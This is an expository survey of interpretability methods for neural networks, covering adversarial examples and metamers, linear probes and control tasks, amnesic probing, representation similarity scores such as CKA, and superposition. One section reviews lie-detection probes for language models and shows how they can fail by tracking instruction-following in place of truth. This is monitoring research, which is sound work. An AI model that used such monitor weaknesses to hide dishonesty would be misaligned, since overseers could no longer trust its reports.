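An adversarial example changes a network's answer when it wouldn't change a person's, which shows that the network is too sensitive. Layers can also be too invariant. An unrecognisable metamer reveals this because the layer's representation stays the same even though a person sees something else. Sabour and colleagues' images show both faults. The representation of each image moves too far from that of its source and ends up next to that of a guide image that looks nothing like it.

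A layer can be too sensitive to small perturbations or too invariant to large changes, and fixing one fault doesn't necessarily fix the other. A layer that outputs zero for every image has a Lipschitz bound of 0, so no perturbation can change its output, but it makes all images metamers of one another. A layer that copies its input passes the metamer test without recognising anything, which is why Feather and colleagues treat a failure as informative and a pass as weak evidence.

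Trained networks can also differ in one fault but not the other. Feather and colleagues compared two modified AlexNets, one with filters that prevent false patterns when the network reduces an image's resolution, and one that starts with noisy filters modelled on the visual cortex. The two were equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but the first had much more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and the recognisability of last-layer metamers had a rank correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Something about adversarial training makes a network's invariances more like a person's, but greater robustness doesn't reliably come with more human-like invariances.

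## Testing what each layer makes available

Single units can be polysemantic, and the images that most strongly activate a random mixture of units can look as coherent as those for a single unit. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubts about single neurons led researchers to look for meaning in groups or patterns of neurons instead. They can then test what information a whole layer makes available without first choosing which units to interpret.

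The toy layer from the first section shows what a test of single units can miss. Suppose the task is to distinguish images that are brighter on one side from balanced ones:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0), brighter on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), brighter on the right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5), balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A is off for both the right-bright and balanced images, and unit B is off for both the left-bright and balanced images. Neither unit is enough for the task on its own, but their sum is.

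### Linear probes

A linear probe finds a useful combination of units from labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes to compare the layers of image classifiers:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run labelled images through the network and record the activations h at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels from h. Only W and b change.
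4. Measure the classifier's error on new images.
5. Repeat for the other layers and plot the error against depth.

Step 3 is a convex problem, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio reduced each feature map to a single number before training the probes. These are the errors at some of the network's 16 blocks, where random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time:

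| Position | Feature maps | Probe error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

Most of the improvement at deeper layers probably comes from what the layers compute, although deeper probes also had more inputs, which could explain some of it. The error fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 feature maps, and it barely changed when the number of maps doubled to 512 and again to 1,024.

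A low probe error doesn't show that training created the useful features. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random. The first ReLU reduced the error most.

Probes can also reveal problems that don't show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built an MNIST classifier with 128 fully connected layers, which would normally be too deep to train. When they added a connection that bypassed the first half of the layers, the network started to train and its loss fell. But probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half, even though its weights weren't zero.

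### Why probes can improve with depth

As with metamers, later layers can't recover information that an earlier layer has discarded. This is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

A probe measures how much of this information a linear classifier can use, and that amount can increase even as the total falls. In the toy example, no linear classifier can do the task from the pixels, because the balanced image is exactly halfway between the other two. Any flat boundary with both of those on one side has the balanced image there too. After the toy layer, a linear classifier can do the task using the sum of the activations. The layer also loses information, since a completely black image would give the same activations as the balanced one, but the task doesn't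 require telling them apart.

Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this idea by defining information relative to the computation available for extracting it. Computation can therefore create usable information, as when decrypting intercepted messages reveals an opponent's plans.

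The loss directly favours linear separability only in the last layer, so a layer won't necessarily improve on the one before. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that in language models, some intermediate layer did better than the last on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often about halfway through the network. These results probably differ from Alain and Bengio's partly because of the choice of task. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes as the network, while the language models had not been trained for the tasks in the comparison.

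### Transplanting layers between networks

A linear probe can't show whether a layer's features would be useful to further nonlinear layers, or for a different task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested this by moving layers between networks. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each. Network B, trained on the second group, was right on 62.5% of test images. They then built new networks for B's classes:

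1. Copy the first n layers from network A or network B, where n is between 1 and 7.
2. Give the remaining layers new random weights.
3. Train on B's classes, either freezing the copied layers or training them along with the rest.

The results, compared with the original network B, were:

| Source of the copied layers | Copied layers frozen | Copied layers retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network B (same classes) | Worse for n = 3 to 6, especially 4 and 5 | About the same |
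| Network A (other classes) | Slightly worse for n = 3, clearly worse for n = 4 to 7 | Better by 1.6% on average |

The harm from freezing B's own layers is surprising because those layers had already worked well for the same classes. Yosinski and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had learned to work together in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn on their own.

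This control separates two reasons why A's frozen layers do worse. Suppose the original network B scores 60%, a network with B's frozen layers scores 55%, and one with A's frozen layers scores 53%. Broken co-adaptation then accounts for 5 points of the loss, and the specialisation of A's features for A's classes accounts for the other 2. Yosinski and colleagues found that broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss for layers 3 to 5, and specialisation caused most of it for layers 6 and 7. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, so their features are general, at least between these two sets of classes. The subtraction is valid only if co-adaptation is equally hard to relearn in both cases.

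Specialisation matters more when the tasks differ more. When Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet into natural and man-made things, transferring the first seven layers reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for more similar tasks. The transferred layers still worked much better than random ones. Accuracy was close to chance with three or more layers of frozen random weights, although different training settings might have helped.

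So a layer near the output can be the best one for a probe that predicts the network's own classes and the worst one to reuse for other classes. Longer training alone doesn't explain the benefit from retraining A's layers, because networks with B's retrained layers trained for just as long and didn't improve.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can succeed by learning the task from information that has little to do with the property under study. For example, a probe that labels parts of speech could do so just by recognising each word from its representation and memorising that "dog", say, is usually a noun.

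Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes can memorise arbitrary labels. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which tag goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

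They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

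Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from that layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects, however, that selectivity can be low because the representation itself may contain what the control task requires, such as the identity of each word. Using only linear probes also misses information that a layer doesn't store linearly. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes detected correct answers better than linear ones at every layer from the tenth onwards, in all three models tested.

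A control task tests the probe, but the layer itself may also make almost anything easy to read. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed this with networks whose input encoded two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. To distinguish this network from one that had learned to represent the numbers, they reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers explained. At a width of 1,024 units, the numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network and 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. By this and related measures, six pretrained vision models had more structure than a random network, but the tested properties were far from being most of what they represented.

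### Whether the network uses the information

Even if a layer really does represent a property, the rest of the network may ignore it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT by removing the directions that probes used:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the last layer.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every representation, so that the activations no longer vary along them.
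3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Stop when a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Measure how well BERT predicts words from the altered representations.
5. Compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
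| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the information in earlier layers. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing the same information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

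Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six is too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result alone shows that a successful probe doesn't guarantee that later layers use the information. Repeating the removal also matters, because other directions may carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether a network needs that information.

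*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports tests on vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing certain activations changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into thousands of features. Among the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13.0% of the model's answers, compared with 6.1% for 16 features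 aligned only with the probe and 1.0% for random ones. Nearly all the changes were from "true" to "false", and removing the shared features didn't make the model more accurate.

### How reliable probes are in large language models

Researchers want to use truth probes to detect when a language model is lying. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early truth probes had trouble with negated statements, which suggests that they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

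In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such correlations. They instructed models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and collected the false answers along with true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. In a stricter test, they placed both answers after the character's instructions, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the instructions. In another test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

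These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth breaks the format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

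The scores near 0.1 mean that the probes consistently ranked the false answer above the true one, probably because they had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns, a score below chance doesn't mean that the model's activations lacked information about truth.

The new probe's training data included cases where the model had been told to answer incorrectly, which separates truth from obedience. Its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence because they weren't in its training data. Other misleading correlations probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

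Perfect accuracy can also come from badly chosen datasets. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. Each kind came from a different dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise the datasets instead. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could linearly predict. However, this would also have removed any real difference in reasoning, because the dataset and the kind of reasoning always went together. The experiment therefore shows that the original probe result was uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model reasons the same way on all three datasets.

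Some probes pick up more than superficial cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers given only the text. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon also worked on others, though less accurately.

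Probes for a model's uncertainty have generalised less well. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that they worked well on data like their training data but, with one exception, did no better on other data than a baseline that needed no labels. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carried over fairly well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently from one domain to another, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

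Misleading examples may be a bigger obstacle to training probes than a shortage of examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonesty. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. The added examples helped much less when the spam probes had to classify text messages instead of emails.

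## Comparing whole representations across networks

Two networks can learn the same features and store them in different units. Swapping two units, along with their weights, doesn't change what a network computes, so unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. To find out whether two networks have learned the same representation, researchers have to match the units by their activations or use a score that doesn't depend on how the units are numbered.

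### Matching units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. These are the shares of units with a partner above a correlation of 0.5:

| Layer | Units | Units with a partner |
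| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 96 | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 63% |
| conv3 | 384 | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 25% |

Several units could share a partner. When Li and colleagues required every unit to have a different partner, most of the well-matched units kept theirs, but some others ended up with almost unrelated units. This may be because the networks use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one has six units for faces and the other has five, one face unit will be left over.

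A correlation of 0.5 is modest, but random axes would rarely reach it. If a layer had 96 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a second network's units were a random rotation of them, the correlations between the two sets would typically be about 0.1 in size. Units in real layers are correlated with one another, which raises this baseline, but the matches in the first two layers are still good evidence that training favours particular axes.

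Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They did not report how many units matched only as groups. They concluded that the first two layers contain both features stored in single units and features spread over a few units. In the higher layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The networks may have learned different features there, or the fitting procedure may have missed a better mapping.

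### Matching directions

If networks share features but spread them over different units, it makes sense to match directions instead. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, did this with singular vector canonical correlation analysis:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record every unit's activations in the two layers.
2. In each layer, find the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance.
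3. Find one weighted combination of the kept directions in each layer so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible.
4. Find the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and repeat until one layer has no directions left.
5. Average the correlations.

Step 2 removes low-variance directions, which Raghu and colleagues found to be mostly noise. Steps 3 and 4 are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method.

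Raghu and colleagues applied SVCCA to two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, without retraining. Matching that accuracy took far more units, whether they were chosen at random or for having the highest activations. Even 100 units chosen for their connection to the top 20 directions were less accurate than those directions, so each direction seems to be spread over several units. This supports the 2013 view that the space matters more than its axes, at least for this layer, although a different set of 100 units might have done better.

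### Matching similarities between inputs

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared networks without matching their units or directions. For each network, they measured how similar its representations were for every pair of inputs, and then compared the two sets of similarities. Two networks score highly if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

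Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per unit of the first network, and let Y be the same for the second network. Subtract each column's mean so that every column averages zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals what you would get by listing the inner products between all pairs of inputs in each network, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1.

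Suppose one network has units A and B, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The other has units C and D, which are A and B rotated by 45 degrees:

| Image | A | B | C = (A + B)/√2 | D = (B − A)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Each unit in one network has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with each unit in the other, so unit matching finds only partial matches. But CKA is 1. The four entries of YᵀX each have an absolute value of 2.83, which makes the numerator 32, and XᵀX and YᵀY each have a norm of 5.66, which makes the denominator 32 as well. The rotation changes every unit but preserves all distances between the images' representations.

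### What a score should ignore

Using a score that ignores rotation assumes the 2013 claim that the space matters and not the axes. The score can't provide evidence for that claim, because it would be the same whether every unit had a clear meaning or none did. Kornblith and colleagues defended ignoring rotation partly by arguing that a fixed rotation of a layer's activations doesn't change how the next layer trains, provided the next layer's random starting weights favour no direction.

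Kornblith and colleagues objected that CCA ignores all invertible linear changes. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a change can generally turn any representation of those inputs into any other, so a score that ignores these changes can't distinguish the representations. CCA also discards scale. In the example, tripling A's activations would leave the canonical correlations with the original units at 1 but lower CKA to 0.78. They consider scale informative because the directions with the most variance tend to be similar across networks trained from different random weights.

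A stricter choice for ReLU networks is to ignore only reordering and positive rescaling of units, since only these changes pass through ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues built scores that do this. One of them rescales every unit to the same length, finds the best one-to-one pairing of units between the networks and measures the remaining distance. For pairs of small CIFAR-10 networks, it gave a similarity of 0.62 at the third layer and 0.44 at the tenth, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 for a similar score that ignores any rotation. Scores are expected to be lower when they ignore fewer changes, so these numbers alone don't show which score is better.

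In a more practical test, Godfrey and colleagues joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a "stitching" layer, and trained only that layer. When it could apply any linear map and add constants, the joined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy still fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. Much of the difference between these networks is therefore in the order and scale of their units, but some features seem to be spread over different combinations of units.

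### Identifying corresponding layers

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity scores. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. The scores identified it this often:

| Score | Correct layer |
| --- | --- |
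| CCA, two versions | 1.4% and 10.6% |
| SVCCA, two versions | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing would be right about one time in ten. CKA clearly did best on these networks, but on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the scores did better than chance and one version of CCA was among the best. The check also tests only one use of a score. A score could pass because it reflects a layer's general statistics, yet fail to capture differences that affect the network's answers.

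CKA detected a fault that linear probes confirmed. In a network made eight times as deep by repeating layers, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. Probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### Changing the score without changing the network

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA can change greatly while a network's behaviour stays the same, for example when the representations of only some inputs are shifted. In the example with units A and B, suppose a second network is identical except that image 1 has activations of (10, 10) instead of (1, 1). A classifier that checks only the signs of the activations gives the same answers for all four images, but CKA between the two networks is 0.55.

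Rescaling can distort CKA even more. Scaling up a ReLU unit and shrinking its outgoing weights to match doesn't change the network's function, but doing this to a single unit in a layer of 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance can push CKA down towards 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function, even if the only difference is that one has duplicate units.

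So a low CKA score doesn't prove that two networks work differently. These constructions don't show how often ordinary training produces such misleading scores. CKA's success at matching layers suggests that it often captures real similarities, but relying on it alone is risky.

### Whether robust networks are more alike

High similarity scores can also mislead. In the blog post *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones gives the example of one network with a unit that detects cats' ears and another with a unit that detects cats' tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the units correlate strongly even though they respond to different things.

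*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) uses image inversion to separate such features. The method starts with an image of another class, such as a toucan, and changes it until one network's representation of it matches its representation of a cat photograph. If the network uses only tails, the toucan should gain a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, and a network that relies on ears should respond differently.

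Nine architectures trained on ImageNet had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary photographs, but much lower scores on inverted images. Adversarial training increased the similarity across architectures. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) independently found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made networks with different architectures share more invariances.

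The low scores for ordinary networks partly reflect how inversion works. Engstrom and colleagues found that an ordinary network's inverted image often looks almost the same as the starting image. Another network may therefore respond to it as it would to the starting image. This means the test also measures how well perturbations transfer between networks, and robust networks have an advantage because their inverted images change visibly.

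*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with CKA and three other scores. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, all four generally rose with robustness, so the result isn't specific to CKA. But on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only a score based on nearest neighbours rose reliably. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

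As robustness increased, pairs of networks agreed less often about ordinary photographs, even though their representations became more similar. Klabunde and colleagues traced this to the final classification layer. When they replaced it with a newly trained linear probe, the networks agreed more often, although the probes were less accurate than the original classifiers. By three of the four scores, the representations were more similar for images on which the networks disagreed. An interpretation of one robust network's features may therefore apply to another, even when the two networks classify images differently.

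### Whether representations converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of vision and language models converge as the models grow, even though one kind of model learns from images and the other from text. They suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

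Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest other images in a vision model's representation and, for its caption, the ten nearest other captions in a language model's representation. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Stronger language models tended to score higher. Like CKA, the score doesn't change when a representation is rotated, so it can't show whether models use the same units.

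Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance, for two reasons. First, their layers are wider. For two independent sets of random activations with d units and n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d), so unrelated layers score about 0.5 when they have as many units as inputs. Second, larger models have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

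They corrected for both effects as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original score is below τ.

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall shape of the space. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

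Other researchers dispute that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of score differ in both scale and what they compare. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in CKA. They consider it an open question whether the overall shape converges.

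One problem with neighbour overlap is that the nearest of 1,024 images may not be very similar to the original. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched 15 million image-caption pairs instead, in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance (less than 0.000001), but identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make.

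Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop, so the larger collection alone can't explain it. Koepke and colleagues also found that more detailed captions didn't close the gap, and that the benefit from stronger language models levelled off among recent ones. Their results support agreement on broad categories much better than convergence to a single representation. They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' "local" agreement is quite coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection.

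Some of the similarity between networks may come from their architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score doesn't show that models learned the same thing. This comparison doesn't test whether trained models become more alike as they improve.

Convergence may also depend on what the data have in common. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, who found that alignment between different types of data varied with how much information they shared. Hadgi and colleagues (2025) found weaker alignment for models trained only on 3D shapes unless the researchers carefully selected which directions to compare.

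Supporters of the hypothesis see the evidence differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes representations that can align perfectly in a simplified type of network, which has no activation functions in the part analysed. This shows that training can produce convergence in principle, but doesn't establish how closely the representations of large vision and language models align.

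## Superposition as a link between mixed units and adversarial examples

A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may have far more than 100 useful features to represent. It can represent more by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This would explain why one unit often responds to several unrelated things, since there are too few units for each feature to have its own. It might also explain adversarial examples, because a slight change to one feature would also change the network's values for features with overlapping directions, and an attacker can combine many such changes. Superposition would then be a common cause of the two findings that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013.

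### Why sparsity makes superposition affordable

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy model that compresses n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the values of the features, and column W_i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by the importance I_i of each feature.

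Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum measures interference, the false signal that one feature adds to another when their directions overlap. The best linear solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest.

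The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If only feature i is active, with a value of 1, it adds ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)² to the error on feature j. When the two directions have a negative inner product, the ReLU removes the false signal, and a negative bias can also remove the signal when the inner product is small and positive. Interference then does harm mainly when several features are active at once. If each feature is independently active with probability p, ignoring a feature causes an error on a fraction p of inputs, while two given features are active together on only p² of them. Superposition therefore helps more than it harms when features are sparse, meaning that they are usually absent. Elhage and colleagues consider sparsity realistic, since most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head.

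### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that three equally important features each have a value of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that the network has two hidden dimensions. It can point the three directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of them have an inner product of −0.5. With zero biases, the network does this:

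| Active features | Hidden activations | Before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The triangle's average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output p for the third, for an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.5 its error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the alternative, but at p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller.

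Elhage and colleagues measure each feature's share of a dimension by dividing ‖W_i‖² by the sum of (Ŵ_i·W_j)² over all features j, where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. For the triangle, each share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, so the three shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

Probing only the first hidden unit would show an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two. The unit responds to all three features, even though each feature has a definite direction.

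Trained models behaved similarly. When Elhage and colleagues compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions, a model trained on dense features represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, the model stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions. With ten features and five units, each unit represented a single feature if features were active at least half the time. When features were active only 5% to 8% of the time, every unit was mixed. Mixed units can also appear without superposition, when features at right angles to each other are rotated away from the unit axes (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

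### How small changes add up on one feature

Suppose a layer's activations are h = Σ a_i v_i, where a_i is the value of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length 1. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

The sum on the right is the interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because most of the a_i are zero. An attacker can make it large by changing many features at once.

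Suppose feature j is absent and overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 or −0.1 each, which is roughly what happens when 100 features share 50 dimensions. The attacker changes each of the other features by 0.05, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering the rest. Each change adds 0.005 to the network's reading of feature j, so together they add 0.5. If the signs of the changes were random, the total would typically be about 0.05, and a bias of −0.2 would remove it. The same bias reduces the attacker's 0.5 only to 0.3, so the network treats feature j as present.

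This is the same calculation as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels, and the choice of norm matters again. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, an attacker can move the reading by 0.05 without superposition and by 0.55 with it. If the L2 norm is fixed instead, superposition increases the largest possible change in the reading by only a factor of √2, because even without it an attacker could put the whole perturbation into feature j. The factor for squared error is 2, which is also the number of features per dimension in this example.

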